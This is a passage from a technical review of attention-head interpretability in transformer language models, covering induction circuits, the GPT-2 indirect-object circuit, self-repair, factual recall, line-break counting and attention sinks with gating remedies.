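In the reverse test, the researchers randomised the first layer and the six circuit heads in the trained model, and only 6% of the benefit remained. They also built the circuit by hand, measuring how the trained heads worked and writing new matrices to do the same. The model with the hand-built circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the model that had gone through the first training and 88.4 for one without it. This is unusually strong evidence for an account of a circuit, because the researchers reproduced the circuit's effect from their description of it.

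The study also shows how a head can attend to the previous token when the model uses rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys. The MLP in the first layer adds much the same vector at every position. The previous-token heads compute their queries and keys mainly from this constant, so these hardly vary with the words in the text. The score then depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens:

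$$s(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

Here $p$ indexes the pairs of entries, and $\theta_p$ is the angle by which pair $p$ rotates per token. The head's matrices determine the strength $A_p$ and the offset $\varphi_p$. The fastest-rotating pairs make the score peak at a distance of one token. The slowest pairs add roughly the same negative amount at every short distance, which pushes the scores of more distant tokens below zero.

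One of these heads put an average weight of 0.99 on the previous token. That weight fell to 0.08 without the fast pairs and to 0.03 when the researchers set the MLP's output to zero, but it was 1.00 when they replaced that output with its average. Removing both previous-token heads lowered one induction head's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.01, so that induction head depended on them.

Most of the head start disappeared after about 15 to 30 million words, once the models that started from random matrices had formed their own induction heads. After 300 million words, perplexity was 32.9 with the first English training and 33.2 without it, a difference within the variation between runs. The hand-built circuit also handles only exact repeats, where the match depends on one preceding token.

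### Induction from both sides

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, and they can use the text on both sides of a gap. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, compared small diffusion models with ordinary left-to-right models of the same design. All the models had one to three attention layers and no MLPs. They tested whether the models could recover a masked token in a block of random tokens by using another copy of the block.

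In two-layer diffusion models, a second copy of a sequence made the correct token about 60 times as probable, whether that copy came before or after the masked one. In the first layer, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the next token. Induction heads in the second layer used this information about neighboring tokens to find the matching position and copy the token from it. As in left-to-right models, this ability required two layers and appeared suddenly during training.

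In the "Mr Dursley" example, the current token is "Mr", so its own vector can supply the query. In a diffusion model, the current token is a mask, and every mask starts with the same vector. First-layer heads must therefore bring information about neighbouring tokens to the mask as well as to the possible source, so the circuit uses both query and key composition.

Catruna and Radoi also tested cases where the tokens to the left and right of a gap support different answers. They used random tokens, but an example in words would be filling the gap in "Mr ___ smiled" when the surrounding text contains "Mr Dursley frowned" and "Mrs Potter smiled". The left neighbour supports "Dursley" and the right neighbour supports "Potter". In such cases, the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head moved the prediction towards the answer that matched on the right,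 and ablating the next-token head moved it towards the one that matched on the left.

When the four tokens to the left of the gap were visible and the four to the right were masked, the two-layer diffusion models gained 2.23 nats from the repetition, less than the 3.46 nats gained by the left-to-right models. With all eight neighbours visible, the diffusion models gained 4.39 nats.

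## Groups of heads that carry out a task (2022 to 2026)

An induction circuit needs only two heads. Starting in 2022, researchers identified larger groups of heads that carry out whole tasks, and found that their look-ups combine in several ways. When GPT-2 small chooses between two names, heads in successive layers pass a signal along. When a model recalls a fact, MLPs gather information at one token, and heads in later layers pick out the part needed to complete the prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break a line, several heads in the same layer each supply part of a number.

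### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the model has to pick the name that occurs only once. The researchers generated many such sentences from 15 templates. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of the sentences.

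They traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | records where "John" occurred before |
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as preceded by "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | also records where "John" occurred before |
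| Inhibition | last "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | last "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | last "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | last "to" | varies | copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The process begins at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. The previous-token and induction heads separately provide the same information. An induction head would normally raise the logit of "went", the word after the first "John", but here later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John".

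At the last "to", the inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the pointer from there (value composition). Their output then changes the queries of the name movers (query composition). Suppose a name mover would otherwise give "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" the same score. If the inhibition heads lower each score for "John" by 2, the weight on "Mary" rises from 0.33 to 0.79, counting only these three tokens. The name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so it now copies mostly "Mary".

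Wang and colleagues found this chain by working backwards from the logits with path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component, while path patching replaces it only for a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's queries, and excludes routes through other heads. The replacement output came from a sentence with the same structure but three different names, so that it had no correct answer.

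The first step was to patch each head's path to the logits. Three heads in the last three layers, the name movers, substantially raised the correct name's advantage, and two others, the negative name movers, lowered it. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries revealed four inhibition heads, and patching the paths into those heads' values led to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

Further swaps showed that the duplicate-token and induction heads passed on mainly where the repeated name had occurred, and much less which name it was. Replacing their outputs with ones that pointed to the wrong position reduced the correct name's advantage by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Replacing them with outputs from a sentence that had a different name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

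### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three different names. The correct name kept 87% of its usual advantage. They call this measure faithfulness. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers did about as well, so high faithfulness does not prove that a circuit is complete.

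A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. The two behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, 87% of the original advantage. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

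The circuit also leaves out what the MLPs do. The model could still do the task when any one MLP other than the first was removed, but not when all the MLPs after the first were removed.

Because the circuit suppresses repeated names, the researchers predicted that repeating the correct name would cause errors. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. The model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John". "Mary" still usually had the higher probability, which simple suppression of repeated names does not explain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later examined why.

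Other researchers have checked the circuit with different methods. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes an automated search that found the same three name movers, both negative name movers and three of the eight backups. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. For instance, Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads, so the 87% figure depends on that testing method.

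Some of these heads also serve other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the heads that the larger GPT-2 Medium uses for this task with those it uses to answer questions about the colour of an object in a list. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same for both. The overlap depends on the task, though. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for comparing numbers shared essentially no heads with the one for names.

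A model trained only to find the unrepeated name needs far fewer heads than GPT-2 uses. Adhikari's one-layer model needed two, and with one head it could not tell which of the two names was correct. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be more complicated because GPT-2 must also handle many other tasks.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the correct name's advantage fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of them had behaved much like name movers, while others had attended to both names equally or mostly to "John".

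This response is called self-repair, and it makes ablation results hard to interpret. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with their own prompts and found that removing the name movers changed the advantage by only 0.28 from an original 2.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Ablating the name movers alone would therefore make both groups look unimportant. Self-repair may be one reason Michel and colleagues could remove most heads of a translation model one at a time with little loss.

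Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that the model learns to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts.

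Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit. The total effect was usually smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. Self-repair was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the predicted token's logit and did so less after the ablation.

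### Copy suppression

Negative name movers contribute to self-repair in a similar way to those MLPs. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero). In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

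Both of the head's circuits fit this description. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a query built from the prediction of that token matched the token's own key better than any other. For 84.70%, the token was among the ten that the head suppressed most when it attended to that token. When the researchers removed everything the head did except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text remained. This is stronger evidence than a result on one kind of sentence, but it does not explain when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

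In the task with two names, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads suppress "Mary". Once researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress and stop suppressing the correct name. McDougall and colleagues found that this accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads contributed in a different way.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in several model families on ordinary training text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, their measure of self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token. It rarely restored the whole loss, though it sometimes restored more than the head had contributed.

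Part of the effect came from normalisation, which divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, and all the remaining contributions grow. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, the logit changes by

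$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, let the original logit be 10 and the lost direct effect 0.5. If $S/S'$ is only 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain the whole phenomenon.

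### Whether backups switch on

Gong and colleagues proved that a backup head that does nothing in the intact model can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by any score computed on that model one head at a time. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

On the known circuit, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal damaged the model equally, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. On eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the heads that the method selected also made circuits more complete than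 adding random heads did.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that the later component responds to the earlier one all the time, and that an ablation only makes this visible. To test the idea, they varied the earlier component's signal gradually. They measured the later component's contribution to the correct answer, $E$, and fitted a straight line:

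$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two possible answers, and at −1 it favours the wrong one. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight. In a made-up example where "own" is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.2 once the signal is gone. The component would look like a backup that had switched on, although its rule had not changed.

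In the main experiments, four models from different families had to classify statements as true or false. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, but their study covered different tasks and components. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

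These results are evidence against a simple switch for most of the tested components. They don't contradict Gong and colleagues' measurements, which compare only two states and so are compatible with either a switch or a slope. But three of the ten heads did not fit. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the components in the true-or-false task because those components wrote words related to truth, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

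### Recalling a fact

To continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must use knowledge from training, whereas in the task with two names the answer is in the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this kind of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

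They first tested in which layers information reaches the last token, "by". They set the scores between "by" and chosen earlier tokens to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, so that no head could carry information directly from those tokens to "by". They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer might already have crossed in another.

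Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation "is owned by", reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. So the last token receives the relation first and then information from the subject.

By then, the vector for the subject's last token represents much more than the subject's name. Geva and colleagues multiplied this vector by the output matrix, as if the model were about to predict a word from it. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The share of each subject's top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

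The early MLPs supplied most of this information. In GPT-2, setting their output at the subject's last token to zero for ten layers in a row reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention parts reduced it by less than 30%.

Attention then picked out the required fact. In 68.2% of the prompts, the model's final answer was the highest-scoring word in at least one layer's attention output at the last token. The same was true of MLP outputs in 31.3% of the prompts. The share for attention fell to 30.2% when the researchers blocked attention to the subject, and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to all non-subject positions, including the last token itself.

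The heads did more than copy the most prominent word from the subject's vector, since the answer ranked about 1,000th there on average but first in the attention output. Some heads also seemed to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of the successful cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's OV circuit linked a word in the subject directly to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads.

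For "Beats Music is owned by", the three steps are then:

1. Early MLPs add many facts about the company to the vector at "Music".
2. Attention brings the relation, ownership, to "by".
3. Heads in later layers attend from "by" to "Music" and write "Apple".

The blocking experiments are good evidence for the order of steps 2 and 3, because they change what the model can do. The evidence about the contents of the vectors is weaker because it relies on the output matrix, which is meant for the last layer and gives only an approximate reading of earlier ones. The account also covers only successful recall because of how the prompts were selected.

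Later research found that the division of work between MLPs and attention varies by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but attention plays the larger role in storing facts in Qwen-type models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall as additive, so the answer may come from several contributions rather than one decisive step. McGrath and colleagues' experiments on the same collection of facts showed that when one attention layer fails, another can partly take over, so a head that extracts a fact in the intact model may not be the only one that can.

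### Counting characters to break a line

Many documents in a model's training data have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a document, the model must start a new line when the next word will not fit. It has to count characters, although it receives only tokens, which vary in length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly.

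The average vectors for the different counts lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Nearby counts have similar vectors, and no vector has to be very long. If the model stored the count as the length of a vector in one direction, then with 150 possible counts, either the longest vector would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart.

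Five heads in the first layer do most of the initial counting. Each starts by attending to the last line break. After a number of tokens that differs from head to head, it begins to spread its attention over the most recent tokens instead. The amount of attention on the line break therefore roughly indicates how far into the line the current token is.

The OV circuit converts this into characters, at about four per token. For example, a hypothetical head might attend only to the line break for the first 4 tokens, then be able to spread its attention over up to 8 more. While it attends to the line break, its output indicates a count of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once it stops, its output indicates about 12 × 4 = 48. The head also corrects this estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

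One such head can do little more than separate the start of a line from the rest. But if three heads switch after 5, 10 and 15 tokens, and only the first two have switched, the current token must be between 10 and 15 tokens into the line. The real heads change more gradually but combine in a similar way. Each head's output lies along nearly a single direction, and the sum of the outputs forms a curve on which many counts have distinct positions.

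The five heads together account for 93% of the variation in the character count, and 11 heads from the first two layers account for 97%. The second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate. Each head outputs a weighted mixture of its inputs, so without help from MLPs one head cannot bend the curve much more than its inputs already do, and the task requires several heads.

The model must then compute how much space is left. The vectors at the line breaks contain the widths of earlier lines. In later heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the QK circuit rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a slight offset, with the curve for line width. The score is therefore highest when the count is a little below the width, and the head then attends to the line break and signals that the end of the line is near.

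The first boundary head the researchers examined gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so one head is again not enough to distinguish these cases. Two other heads in the same layer respond most strongly at different distances, and the three outputs together distinguish them.

Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates most cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

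Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the vectors. Removing the six dimensions for the character count raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a text where the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", they could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count. The model's line breaking therefore depends on this representation. How the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit remains unexplained.

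It is less clear how far the result applies to other models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a result that contradicts Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Other roles, and which ones recur

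Researchers have named many other kinds of head. In the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) group them into four stages: recalling knowledge, identifying information in the text, reasoning, and preparing the answer. They took the stages from accounts of human thinking and note that a model may move back and forth between them. The scheme is useful for sorting findings, but the analogy with human thinking is not itself evidence that models work in stages.

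In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads with the narrow role of turning an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". In models of different designs and sizes, these heads relied on similar features, which track a number's remainder after division by 10. The heads also do other jobs.

Other studies looked for heads that play a role in reasoning. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, split complex questions into steps and labelled each step with a function, such as retrieval or logical reasoning. They trained small classifiers to find heads whose activity was associated with each function. In several model families, only a small share of heads was strongly associated with any one function. Removing these heads worsened reasoning, and strengthening them improved it.

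In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used short logic problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". To answer, a model must keep track of which value belongs to which letter, which is known as binding. They describe three kinds of head. In early layers, splitting heads attend to the commas between statements. In middle layers, transmission heads gather the information in each part of the problem at that part's last token. From the middle layers onwards, fact-retrieval heads attend from a letter or the final question back to "True" or "False".

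Activation patching supports this account of binding. In the middle layers, the information that decides the answer moves from the token "True" or "False" to the place where the formula uses the letter. The movement was clearest in Qwen3, weaker in Llama 3.1 and negligible in Mistral. Chen and colleagues compare their findings with earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found vectors that link entities to their attributes.

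| Role | What the head does | Model | Evidence | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Passes on information about the preceding token | GPT-2 small | Two heads affected the answer through the keys of induction heads | Wang and colleagues, 2022 |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the logit of a word the model is about to repeat | GPT-2 small | This function alone preserved 76.9% of one head's effect | McDougall and colleagues, 2023 |
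| Successor | Moves to the next item in a series | Several designs and sizes | Shared number features; the heads helped predict such series in training text | Gould and colleagues, 2023 |
| Binding (fact retrieval) | Finds the value that belongs to a letter | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral | Attention patterns, patching and ablation; clearest in Qwen3 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
| Reasoning functions | Supports steps such as retrieval or logic | Several families | Removing the heads hurt reasoning; strengthening them helped | Ma and colleagues, 2025 |

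Previous-token and induction heads have the strongest evidence of recurring across model families, since researchers have found them in GPT-2, Pythia and several other models. Successor heads also appear in models with different designs. The evidence on copy suppression comes mainly from GPT-2 small. Olsson and colleagues had noticed some heads in other models that lower the logit of a repeated continuation, and McDougall and colleagues think these belong to the same type.

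The roles of heads in larger circuits recur less exactly across models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with a direct effect on the choice between names, but not all of them attended to the names. Chen and colleagues found that all three model families processed the facts first, then the formula and then the question, but removing heads affected each family differently. In Qwen3, removing the heads with a given role did far more damage than removing random heads. In Llama 3.1, removing eight heads with any of the named roles did about as much damage as removing more, so the roles were not clearly distinct. In Mistral, even removing random heads did serious damage.

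Llama 3.1 and Mistral also did much worse at the task, getting about 64% and 65% of answers right when the facts came first, compared with 87% for both Qwen3 models. The blurred roles may therefore reflect weak performance as much as a difference in design. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and others, which found that the heads responsible for a function can change during training and between model sizes while the overall method stays the same.

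## Heads in long texts: those that rest on the first token and those that retrieve (2023 to 2026)

The stored keys and values for a long text take up a lot of memory, and much of what researchers know about heads in long texts comes from attempts to reduce it. They found that many heads put most of their weight on the first token but take almost no information from it. A few heads find a relevant passage far back in the text and copy from it.

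### Discarding the first token

The simplest way to save memory is to keep only the most recent keys and values. Xiao, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), using Llama 2 13B and a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, so the model's predictions were useless. It fell to 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020.

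Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, heads in all but the first two layers attended heavily to the first token, even though the opening words of a book rarely help to predict a word thousands of tokens later. They named such tokens attention sinks. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the position of these tokens mattered far more than their content. The end-of-passage token that Clark and colleagues had noticed in BERT is an earlier example of an attention sink.

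The damage comes from softmax, which makes each head's weights sum to one. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90 and all the others 0.10 between them. Once the first token leaves memory, each remaining weight becomes ten times as large. The head then adds a large mixture of tokens that it had almost ignored, and many other heads do the same.

Performance dropped much more in some models than in others. The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books. Each model stored the same total number of tokens in every column.

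| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues suspected that some models need several sinks because their training texts did not all begin with the same token, and they trained small models to test this. A model trained with a special trainable token at the start of every text reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only that token and the recent ones in memory. An ordinary model reached 18.49 when it kept the first token and the recent ones, and 18.05 when it kept the first two and the recent ones.

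Keeping only the keys and values of the first four tokens and a window of recent ones let existing models process 4 million tokens without breaking down. The models still could not use all 4 million, because a model cannot retrieve anything from a token whose key and value have been discarded.

### A way to do nothing

A head cannot set all its weights to zero, but it can put most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector. For example, suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and every other value vector has length 5. With a weight of 0.95 on the first token, the mixture has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.345. The first token suits this purpose because the causal mask leaves it visible to every later token.

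Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In the example they plotted, the beginning token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but rests on the first token in Wikipedia articles.

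*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a specific task requires an attention sink. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero at every other position. As the error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, its attention weight on the first token must approach one at every position without the trigger.

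The proof relies on the head using the same value matrix at every position. If the head puts noticeable weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, the value matrix must shrink their contents to almost nothing. The head then cannot output their average when the trigger appears. ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, can do the task perfectly without a sink. For softmax models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position.

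Experiments on language models also point to the sum-to-one rule as a cause of attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks develop during training, but not in models of up to 1 billion parameters that use a sigmoid function. A sigmoid gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without forcing the weights to add up to one. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) compares two matched models with 7 billion parameters, one using softmax and the other sigmoid. The softmax model concentrated its attention more on single tokens and was more likely to form sinks.

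### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues agree that sinks let heads do nothing, but they also ask why a model would want so many inactive heads. Their answer is that each attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and too much mixing over many layers would make the vectors too similar to be useful. Sinks slow this down. The researchers derived a limit on how much a small change to token $i$'s starting vector can alter token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers:

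$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The sum covers every route from $i$ to $j$ through the tokens $k_1$ to $k_{L-1}$. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ adds up the weights of all the heads in a layer, plus a term for information that stays at the same token. $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. Attention weight on the first token leaves less for the routes between other tokens, which lowers the overall limit given by the formula. The formula treats the attention patterns as fixed, although changing a token can also alter them.

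Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" with "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the beginning token. However, in a small model trained with that token always in first position, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of the effect in Gemma may therefore come from giving the model input unlike its training data.

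If the account is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones. This fits the account, but it could also be because longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens. Their small weights add up, so a sink is more useful for a head that should do nothing.

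*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) offers a third explanation, that sinks adjust how much each head contributes and bias some heads towards nearby words. The paper also studies massive activations, which are extremely large entries in the vectors of a few tokens, often including the first. Early MLPs usually create these entries, and late layers cancel them.

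Massive activations help explain how a head can recognise the first token whatever word it is. If a few entries in that token's vector are thousands of times larger than the rest, normalisation shrinks the others to almost nothing. The normalised vector is then nearly the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that match its key. But Sun and colleagues could suppress massive activations and keep the sinks by changing the normalisation. They could also suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. A good language model therefore does not need sinks, although a model without them may limit mixing in another way.

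### Output gates and learned sinks

If heads use sinks to do nothing, giving them another way to do nothing should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after each head has mixed the values:

$$r_i' = r_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

$r_i$ is the head's value mixture for token $i$, and $W_g$ is an additional trained matrix. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ produces numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, no matter which tokens it attends to.

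Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token. The column for large entries gives the largest entry in the residual stream, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Large entries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate gate for each entry of each head's mixture | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
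| One gate for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Gate on the values before mixing | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Gate that ignores the text | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The sinks nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the current token, and it could close almost completely. A gate on the values depends on the token that supplies the information, so it cannot switch a head off for just one of the tokens attending to that token. Gating the values removed most of the massive activations but left much of the attention to the first token, which is further evidence that sinks don't need massive activations.

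These results are strong evidence that sinks serve as an off switch. They do not show what the switch is for, because a head with a closed gate also mixes very little. All the gates also improved perplexity, but partly because they let the model compute something more complex between the value matrix and the output projection, which act as a single linear step without a gate.

Gates made little difference to performance at text lengths the models had trained on. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.77 on RULER, a set of long-text tests, and the ordinary model scored 79.50. When the researchers adjusted the position encoding to allow 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 at that length and the ordinary model 31.65. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the change.

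OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a different remedy. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, each head has a learned score $b$ that takes part in the softmax as if it belonged to an extra token, but the model discards the weight that this score receives. The remaining weights can therefore sum to less than one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as computing the ordinary weights and multiplying them all by a gate, $g_i = \sum_m e^{s_{im}} / (e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}})$. For example, if $b$ is 5 and a head attends over three tokens that all have scores of 0, the gate is 3 / (148.4 + 3), or about 0.02, and the head's output is close to zero. If one of the tokens has a score of 8 instead, the gate rises to about 0.95.

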